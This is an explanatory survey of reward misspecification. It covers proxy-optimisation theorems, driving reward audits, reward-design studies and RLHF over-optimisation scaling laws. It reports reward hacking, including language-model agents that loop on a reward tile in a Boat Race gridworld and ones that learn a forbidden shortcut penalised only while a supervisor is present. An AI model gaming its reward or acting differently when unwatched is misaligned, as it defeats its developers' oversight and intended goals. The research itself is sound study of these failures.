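In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) identified conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy must eventually do harm. In their model, the designer cares about several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the system can keep improving one only by reducing another.

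Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. Community well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy includes only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the site starts with 2 each of revenue and quality and 6.7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 17.4. At first, optimising the proxy raises the total, because revenue and quality are scarce. The total reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are 5. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

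The attributes left out of the proxy fall to their minimum because the system can lower any that is still above its minimum and use the freed resources to raise something the proxy counts. In the boat race, the shared resource is time, since steps spent in the lagoon can't be spent racing.

The size of the loss depends on how low the omitted attributes can fall. In the example, diversity and well-being cannot go below zero, so the loss is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns worlds where an omitted attribute can fall very far and where moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. There, fully optimising any fixed proxy that leaves something out pushes the true value below any level the designer names, provided the attribute's minimum is low enough. The theorem assumes that every attribute uses up the shared resource, so an attribute that can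 be preserved without using any of it need not fall.

They also worked out two remedies. One is to have the system hold every omitted attribute constant, although it is hard to build a system that does not affect things nobody has listed. The other is to replace the proxy regularly with one that contains the attributes that matter most at the moment. In the website example, the designers would stop optimising revenue and quality when all four attributes reached 5. Improvement is guaranteed only for small changes, so the system must not change the world faster than people can revise the proxy. The guarantee also assumes that the system does not waste resources. Without that assumption, the best guarantee comes from switching the system off immediately.

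### Staying close to a trusted policy

The main reply to these results is that an imperfect proxy can be useful if the system doesn't optimise it too far, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example also supports this reply. OpenAI wrote in its post on the boat race that imperfect proxies often work well. Skalse and colleagues likewise write that designers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice by taking some care.

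Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, made this reply precise. They consider the definition by Skalse and colleagues too restrictive, because almost no realistic proxy meets it. In their view, designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in the behaviour the designers have in mind. Their own definition therefore starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and requires only that the two rewards have a positive correlation $r$ in the situations that arise under this policy. Reward hacking then means optimising the proxy and getting a lower true return than the base policy.

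They proved a lower limit on the change in true return:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the new policy's average discounted reward per step minus the base policy's. Each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base policy. The quantity $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. It is zero if they behave identically and grows quickly if the new policy spends much of its time on situations and actions that are rare under the base policy.

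Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a new policy raises the proxy by 0.5 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 0.36, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.175 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward may have fallen, but by no more than 0.125 standard deviations. Suppose instead that the base policy of a racing boat spends 1% of its time in a lagoon and the new policy spends half its time there. Treating the lagoon as a single situation, $\chi^2$ is about 24, and the proxy would have to rise by about 3 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. If the base policy never enters the lagoon, the formula gives no guarantee.

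To use this result, a designer subtracts from the proxy reward a penalty that grows with $\chi^2$. AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play was similar, but it compared the probabilities of actions, not the situations the agent reached. The difference matters over long horizons. In the diabetes simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has almost the same action probabilities as the base policy, but over time it drives the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can give a general guarantee like theirs.

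The table shows the true reward in four of their tests. The figures are medians over five runs, and higher is better. Those for traffic and glucose are in thousands. In the tomato gridworld, every plant appears watered to the robot when it is at the sprinkler.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
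| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone gave much worse results than keeping the base policy in every task. With the penalty on situations and actions added, results were always better than the base policy's, though in the pandemic simulation they showed little of the possible improvement.

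These results make the method look somewhat better than it would be in practice, because the table uses the best penalty weight for each task, and finding that weight requires measuring the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward could estimate a weight from the theory, but would have to guess the correlation $r$ to do so. The method also requires a base policy that is already acceptable. Recordings of human players could supply one for the boat race, but no such policy is available for a goal that nobody yet knows how to reach.

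### Language models in a boat race

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, turned the CoastRunners problem into a small test. Its simple grid tasks give the agent a visible reward and score the agent separately with a hidden performance function. With some tuning, two standard agents of the time learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but scored poorly on the hidden function in the tasks where it differs from the reward.

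One of these tasks, Boat Race, is a small circuit with arrow tiles that give the agent a reward when it enters them in the right direction. The hidden score measures progress around the circuit. The agent can collect the reward repeatedly by stepping on and off one arrow tile, without completing a lap.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds to text and gave them to language models. The models received the grid, their position and the available actions, but not the goal or the reward rules. The table shows average scores in Boat Race.

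| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| The same, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

In one run, GPT-5-mini began looping between two cells after step 36 and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. Çağatan and Zhao describe the loop as an exploit, but it looks more like poor play than reward hacking, because GPT-5-mini earned less visible reward than the model that raced and had not been told how the reward worked. A version of the task in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) likewise gives a visible reward of 10 for racing clockwise and −5 for the behaviour labelled as hacking.

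Their training experiments are stronger evidence. Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning on the visible reward to train four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. All four did badly on both measures before training, and afterwards they all moved back and forth over one arrow tile. The two larger models earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, although the largest model's run stopped before it had fully converged.

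Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration, since the models found the loop at once and never tried a full lap. A small bonus for varied output made no difference, and a bonus ten times larger made the models incoherent. In another gridworld, where a forbidden shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present, they also tried finer credit assignment, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer record of past moves, but the models still learned to take the shortcut.

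Their figures for Boat Race suggest a simpler explanation. The trained models earned about 22 by looping, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24 by racing. If the episodes were equally long, discovering the full lap would have added little to a model's visible reward, so more exploration alone might not have changed what it learned.

In another gridworld, the goal was on an island, and models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to end the episode quickly by heading for the water. A penalty on every step can cause this quitting problem. One run with the largest model learned to reach the goal almost every time, but the other runs with that model did not reach it reliably.

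## Driving and a gridworld: how experts write reward functions

OpenAI could check its Dota 2 reward against the win rate, but nobody has an exact score for "drive well". Knox and colleagues examined the driving rewards in 19 publications, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue. They studied ten of the 19 in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they relied mostly on writing to the authors.

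### Eight checks for a reward function

The audit applies eight checks to a reward function. Failing any of the first four shows that the function is flawed, while failing any of the other four is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policies stay the same |
| Order of preference | A drive that people agree is worse has the higher return |
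| Risk tolerance | Driving has a higher return than staying parked even at an unacceptable crash rate |
| Loopholes | Trained policies behave badly in a way that earns reward |
| Missing attributes | Something people care about has no effect on the reward |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the agent did well |
| Incomplete description | The publication leaves out part of the problem |

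Thirteen of the 19 reward functions included shaping, and two more arguably did. Designers penalised cars for leaving the middle of the lane, for changing lanes, for not steering straight and, in one case, for having the turn signal on. Most of these penalties encourage habits that are reasonable but have exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also applies when a car is getting out of the way of an erratic driver.

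Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers studied in detail. None of them separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policies, as potential-based shaping does. One team did report that its racing cars missed the best lines because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes like the circling boat. They suspect designers had already noticed such failures in training and changed the reward to remove them.

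### A crash or a parked car

To test whether the reward functions rank outcomes as people would, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and in seven of those nine the crash had the higher return.

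One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, in 2017. It gave 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained, and subtracted 2 for leaving the lane completely. By Knox and colleagues' reading, it subtracted 0.00002 for a collision with the greatest possible damage, as much as the car gained by moving 0.02 millimetres. On a 1 km trip, they estimated a return of 1,003 for arriving, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked.

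These sums use no discounting, although nearly all the papers trained with it. Discounting would not have fixed the CARLA reward, because the progress comes before the crash. At ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a collision 30 seconds ahead counts for only 5% of its full penalty.

### How many successful trips make up for a crash?

A reward function can rank a parked car above a certain crash and still make dangerous driving worthwhile. To measure this, Knox and colleagues looked for the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If $p$ is the chance of arriving safely, this happens when

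$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose a successful trip returns 100, staying parked returns 0 and crashing halfway returns −900. If $p$ is the probability of a successful trip, driving and parking have the same expected return when $100p - 900(1-p) = 0$, which gives $p = 0.9$, or nine successes for every crash. If each trip is 10 km long, the car covers 90 km on the successful trips and 5 km on the one that ends in a crash. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than parking if the car averages more than 95 km per collision.

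Only two of the nine reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash, and both had a much lower threshold than this. The one for crossing an intersection made driving worthwhile at 0.11 km per collision. The other, from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, had a threshold of 1.02 km.

LeTS-Drive subtracted 0.1 for every tenth of a second, so a car that stayed parked for the full two minutes had a return of −120. A successful trip returned about −31. The collision penalty grew with the square of the speed, and a crash returned about −2,342. (The audit's appendix prints −516, but its final figure follows from −2,342.) With these returns, driving matches staying parked on average at about 25 successes per crash, and each trip was only 40 metres long.

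For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 travels per collision reported to the police, which works out to roughly 2,000 km. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. Even the strictest, LeTS-Drive's, would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often, or about once per kilometre.

The comparison is harsh in some ways. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, and the two strictest covered short trips through difficult places, where collisions are more likely than on an average kilometre of road. But the gap remains large even if we assume that the teenager meets one intersection per kilometre and crashes only at intersections. The teenager would then make about 2,000 crossings per crash, compared with 25 successful trips per crash for LeTS-Drive.

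### Why designers keep the crash penalty small

If parking returns 0 and success returns 100, the crash penalty has to be 100 times the number of successes required per crash. For 10 km trips, matching the drunk teenager's crash rate takes a penalty of about 20,000. Rewards this different in size cause the problems seen in the Atari games, but clipping them to −1 and 1 would reduce the requirement to one success per crash.

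A heavy penalty can also teach the car not to move. With a penalty of 900, a beginner policy that completes half its trips averages −400 by driving and 0 by staying parked. Staying parked is the better choice, but it gives the policy no more practice. Driving is worthwhile for this beginner only if the penalty is below 100, and then it is also worthwhile for any policy that completes more than half its trips.

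Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward should not depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting from a policy that is already fairly good, or treating the lower penalty as temporary shaping. With shaping, the penalty would start small and grow to its true value as the car improves, so the intended policies would still score best under the final reward. A car that completes 95% of its trips, for example, will keep driving with any penalty below 1,900. This is similar to how OpenAI gradually lengthened the horizon in Dota 2, but Knox and colleagues left the experimental test to later work.

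Other terms in a driving reward are also hard to write. If progress is measured by the share of the route covered, a taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Most passengers would prefer the second taxi. Knox and colleagues also suggest measuring every outcome in money so that terms with different units can be added, though weights may not be able to express every trade-off. Governments already price small reductions in the risk of death. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million.

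### Thirty experts and four numbers

Eight of the teams in the audit described how they designed their rewards, and all eight used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched what it did, adjusted the reward and tried again. Knox and colleagues objected that this method can fit the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. It also makes later comparisons unfair, since other algorithms have to learn from a reward tuned for the first one.

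In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this with 30 participants from four American research universities. Each had one hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings for a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner of the grid and water is in another, with walls between some squares. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent can move, eat or drink.

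The agent counts as fed only if it ate on the previous step. To eat, it has to be at the food and not thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on every step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The true objective is the number of steps on which the agent is fed, so an exact reward is 1 when it is fed and 0 otherwise.

Participants could set only four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table compares the exact reward with the one participant P25 chose.

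| State of the agent | Exact reward | P25's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed, but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |

The best policy under P25's reward function is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though each number looks sensible on its own. The reward is highest when the agent is fed and not thirsty, and lowest when it is hungry and thirsty.

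Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance in the smaller of the two grids. On a lucky trip, the agent reaches the food without getting thirsty, eats ten times and walks back thirsty. It earns about 2.7 on the way there, 10 from eating and −9 on the way back, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Most trips go worse, since the agent has only a 39% chance of covering nine steps without getting thirsty. If it stays at the water, it earns 0.3 on every step when it isn't thirsty, which averages nearly 0.2 per step even if thirst keeps returning between drinks. Under the exact reward, the same trip earns 10 and staying at the water earns nothing.

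Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each participant's reward and compared it with the best policy for the exact reward. 83% of the participants had a reward that encoded the task when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. The rest had written a reward that failed in at least some layouts.

The recorded comments show how this happened. At some point, 83% of the participants set a reward by judging how good a single state was. Only 30% mentioned rewards adding up or how often the agent would visit a state. But as in the boat race, small rewards collected on every step can add up to more than a large reward many steps away.

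Participant P23 noticed the problem and explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. P23's reward function still gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

### Shaping that was not needed

All the available algorithms could learn Hungry Thirsty from the exact reward, but 97% of the participants added shaping. They had some reason to, because shaped rewards can speed up learning in this task, and Booth and colleagues scored entries on cumulative performance, which favours fast learning. The ten best entries earned a bonus of 10 dollars. The participants' mistake was not checking whether shaping had changed the best policy.

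Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, which here means that a reward suits one learning method but not others. They used three standard algorithms to test every reward that each participant had tried. They counted overfitting if a discarded reward did clearly better than the participant's final choice with at least one algorithm. This happened for 15 of the 22 participants who could be assessed (68%).

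The threshold for "clearly better" was only 20,000 extra fed steps over 5,000 training episodes, or four per 200-step episode. The test also did not use the participants' own algorithms and settings, so a final choice may have worked well with the method it was designed for. Some differences were very large, though. P20 discarded the reward [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave about 138,000 fed steps with Double DQN, and submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave about 1,000. The numbers in the submitted reward are mostly 50 to 150 times larger, so its scale may partly explain the worse result.

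Booth and colleagues found stronger evidence of overfitting in experiments without participants. They trained agents on thousands of reward functions and ranked the rewards by how often the agents were fed during training. They then changed one part of the learning method and ranked the rewards again. The table shows how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

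| Change | Rewards compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm from PPO to Double DQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| Algorithm from PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |

Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of rewards, because the set of 5,196 excluded only obviously wrong ones. The 107 rewards are a fairer test, since experts wrote them and all encoded the task in the easy layouts. One of them, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], gave about 232,000 fed steps with Double DQN and 107 fed steps with A2C. The exact reward was the best of the 107 for both PPO and A2C.

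The percentages from this study should not be read as error rates for professional reward designers. Seven of the 30 participants were undergraduates, and passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. They had one hour and one small task. But the task had an exact measure of success, which made it easier than most real ones in an important respect. Trial and error is also common outside the study. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had used it for their most recent reward function.

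Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to state the task and one to serve as a setting of the learning algorithm. Researchers can then tune the second freely and still compare algorithms on the first.

### Paying for route completion

Later work on driving tried to make the reward simpler. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a planner, the part of a driving system that decides where to go and how fast, mainly on the share of the route it completed. At each step, the reward is

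$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route covered during the step, so a full route adds up to 100. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ is 1 if the car obeys a particular rule, such as the speed limit, and lower if it doesn't. A serious violation ends the episode, so the car loses the reward it could still have earned. The extra penalty $T$ is 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 for other endings.

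Jaeger and colleagues compared this with the reward of Roach, an earlier planner. Roach's reward adds separate terms for how closely the car matches a desired speed, position and direction, all computed by hand-written rules. Cars trained with it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stopped car earns the full speed reward with no risk of a collision. It could collect this reward again during the next red light by waiting through the short green phase. A reward with a fixed total of 100 per route does not create this incentive.

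Which reward worked better depended on the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps used for each network update. The table shows the driving score on CARLA. This score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each violation.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

Booth and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in their gridworld. A researcher who tested only the smaller mini-batch would have concluded that driving needs the shaped reward. With the larger mini-batch, agents trained on Roach's reward mostly stayed still, which gave them good scores for position and direction.

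Large mini-batches made it practical to train on 300 million steps, and CaRL's score rose to 64. Roach with its original settings scored 22. A planner built from hand-written rules scored 73, but it had information about the test scenarios that a real car would not have. On nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, CaRL scored about 91 out of 100, the best result of any learned planner in the comparison.

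CaRL avoids the audit's objection to shaping better than most earlier rewards, because it measures progress and violations without prescribing a lane or a speed profile. But it fails the test with the parked car. Without discounting, a car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 1 = 49, and a parked car gets 0. On a 1 km route, any crash after the first ten metres scores higher than staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues kept $T$ small on purpose, so that the car would not learn early in training not to drive.

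The small penalty could also affect a car that is already on the road. Suppose another vehicle blocks the route halfway and will never move. Waiting earns nothing, getting past earns 50 for the remaining progress, and a crash subtracts 1. A risky manoeuvre is worth trying if it has more than a 2% chance of success. Training used a discount factor of 0.99, with ten decisions a second and an average speed of about 16 km/h. Discounting at that rate reduces the value of the remaining progress to about 4.6 and raises the threshold to about 18%, which is still far too low for a real road.

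Even so, CaRL had about 85% fewer collisions with vehicles than Roach. A car that crashes early in a route loses most of the reward, so the best policy is still to finish without crashing. The flaw matters more when a safe finish is unlikely, because the reward gives the car almost no incentive to stay where it is. CARLA's own driving score has the same flaw, since a car that crashes halfway scores more than a parked car, which scores zero. Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward to have the same best policy as that score, so it can hardly be a better measure of acceptable risk.

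Jaeger and colleagues' other experiments show that a reward can suit one simulator but not another. For nuPlan, they replaced some of the multiplied penalties with added terms, weighted as in nuPlan's own score, and doubled the training data. Together, these changes improved the result by about 2.5 points. But in preliminary tests on CARLA, the added terms made performance worse, because the car could score well on comfort and safety by not driving. They do not recommend this version for general use. They also tested only PPO, and expect Q-learning methods to have more trouble with their simple reward. All the results come from simulators in which the planner receives exact information about its surroundings.

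### Choosing the weights after training

Another approach is to train one policy on many sets of reward weights. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated traffic with no human driving data. According to Jaeger and colleagues, the method varies the reward weights widely and gives them to the policy as an input. After training, the designer looks for the weights that give the best driving.

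This lets the designer correct a poor choice of weights without training again. But someone still has to choose the weights, usually by trial and error, and repeat the audit's test of preferences for them. Training also takes a trillion recorded steps, according to Jaeger and colleagues, who report that their own method got a similar nuPlan score with a thousandth as many.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation. Even at 20 km/h, that is about 3 million km, far more than any reward function in the audit required. But this figure measures the trained policy, and a policy can drive more safely than its reward requires. The figure also depends on how the simulated traffic behaves.

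Two later papers suggest that planners trained only by self-play do not easily adapt to other traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained planners for 100 billion steps, some with a simple reward for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road, and others with added terms for comfort and lane position. The paper concludes that more training was not enough to close the performance gap between traffic that drives like the planners and traffic that follows a standard rule-based model. It presents varying the reward weights as an effective remedy. *SPACeR* (2025) instead adds a reward for human-like driving, because a policy that only maximises its own reward may behave unpredictably around people.

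The audit's check for loopholes still matters. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a range of reward weights. They almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed intersections without collisions in constructed tests. But they exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate.

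### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. In Eureka, a system that Ma, Liang and colleagues published in 2023, GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several reward functions as computer programs. The system trains an agent on each one and scores the agents with a separate measure of success. It gives the best program and its training statistics back to GPT-4, which writes a new set. Eureka's rewards did better than rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, most of them in robotics.

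Eureka follows one of the audit's recommendations by keeping the measure of success separate from the training reward. It can therefore discard a reward like P25's, because an agent that only drinks would score zero. But the result depends on the tests, since a reward that fails in the other layouts could still be selected if every test had food and water in adjacent corners.

Eureka can still overfit rewards to one learning algorithm, because it selects them by how well that algorithm performs with them. Booth and colleagues raise a similar concern about earlier automated searches, which usually settle on a reward first and then tune the rest of the system around it. They suggest searching for the reward and the other settings together, which would require many more training runs. A precaution that needs fewer runs would be to train new agents on the winning reward, using a second algorithm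 and other discount factors, before relying on it.

Language models can also write rewards with familiar faults, such as the repeated bonuses that *When LLM Reward Design Fails* warns about. P25 wrote a bonus of this kind, which gave the agent 0.3 for each step at the water.

An automated search for a driving reward function would still need someone to supply the measure of success. If that measure were CARLA's driving score, it would provide no basis for rejecting a reward function that ranks crashing halfway through a route above staying parked.

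## Chat assistants: one score for a good answer

Advice has no quantities to count like the metres and collisions that a driving reward can at least use, so developers of chat assistants train a neural network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), human raters in 2022 preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to one with 175 billion that had no comparable training.

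### From comparisons to a score

People see a prompt $x$ with two answers and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising

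$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is now the answer the person chose. If the chosen answer leads by 1, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31.

The gap between two answers' scores reflects how consistently people prefer one, not how much better it is. If 95% of people notice and dislike the same small spelling mistake, the corrected answer scores about 3 points higher. The comparisons also don't fix the zero point of the scale, but this is harmless for a chat assistant because each answer gets one score, whatever its length.

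### The penalty for drift

Writing an answer is an episode in which each action adds a token, a word or part of a word. The reward model scores only the finished answer, so the reward is sparse. Training starts from an assistant that already writes reasonable answers, and the developer keeps an unchanged copy of it as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual objective, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out, is

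$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalises drift from the reference model. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers the assistant now writes, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the two models behave identically, the divergence is zero. For an answer that has become 100 times as likely, the logarithm is 4.6. Training usually applies this penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score at the last one.

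For a fixed $\beta$, the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Only the ratio of the score to the penalty weight matters. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference model writes each of the first two 49% of the time and the third, a rare "hack", 2% of the time. If the reward model scores them 0.56, 0.38 and 0.64, it ranks the two common answers correctly but overrates the rare one.

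| Penalty weight $\beta$ | KL divergence | Chance of the hack | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 2% | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 2% | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 7% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 2.3 | 69% | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 3.8 | 99% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The average score rises all the way down the table, while quality rises and then falls below its starting level. Multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 10, so a developer who scaled up the scores this way at $\beta = 0.1$ would go from the best row to the worst. The entropy bonus in soft actor-critic makes the reward scale matter in the same way.

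### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Asking people to judge answers at every stage of many training runs would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised an assistant against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

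They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, leaves the assistant unchanged but has it write $n$ answers, from which the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ controls the early rise and $b$ the later decline. Both differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers, and returns to its starting value at $d = 5$. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Past the peak, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell.

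Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fit when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger proxies were more robust to optimization, as were proxies trained on more data, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger assistant gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller one's. With only two sizes compared, this is weak evidence against the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found as networks grew.

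Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline alone. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy, but it would never fall. A fall requires errors that grow as the answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers may be better in the training data, but the reward model then keeps rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

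The drift penalty did less than expected. The gold score at any given divergence was about the same with and without it, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. They set the penalty to zero in all their other runs, so their declining curves describe unpenalised training. The curves also can't show what happens when people prefer answers that only look good, because the gold model was correct by definition.

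### What later work confirmed and revised

The curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on the comparisons directly. The curve's error in predicting how often GPT-4 would prefer the assistant's answers was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the decline.

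Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to fit as neatly. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $s$ the spread of true quality between answers, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Drift beyond roughly $\log(pM)$ therefore cannot bring any further guaranteed improvement. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy, since a thousand times as many comparisons support only about 6.9 more units of divergence.

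They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. A multiple of $\sqrt{\log M}$ plus a constant explained 95 to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, even with a third of the labels changed at random. But they selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged assistant instead of training one, and their labels came from a model.

The steep fall in true quality may not be typical of training with a penalty. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (October 2026) reports that 41 to 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, but gold reward levelled off rather than collapsing. These runs used a standard drift penalty, so they don't contradict the 2022 curves, which came from training without one. They suggest that a developer who uses a penalty is more likely to waste training than to ruin the assistant, at least as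 measured by other reward models.

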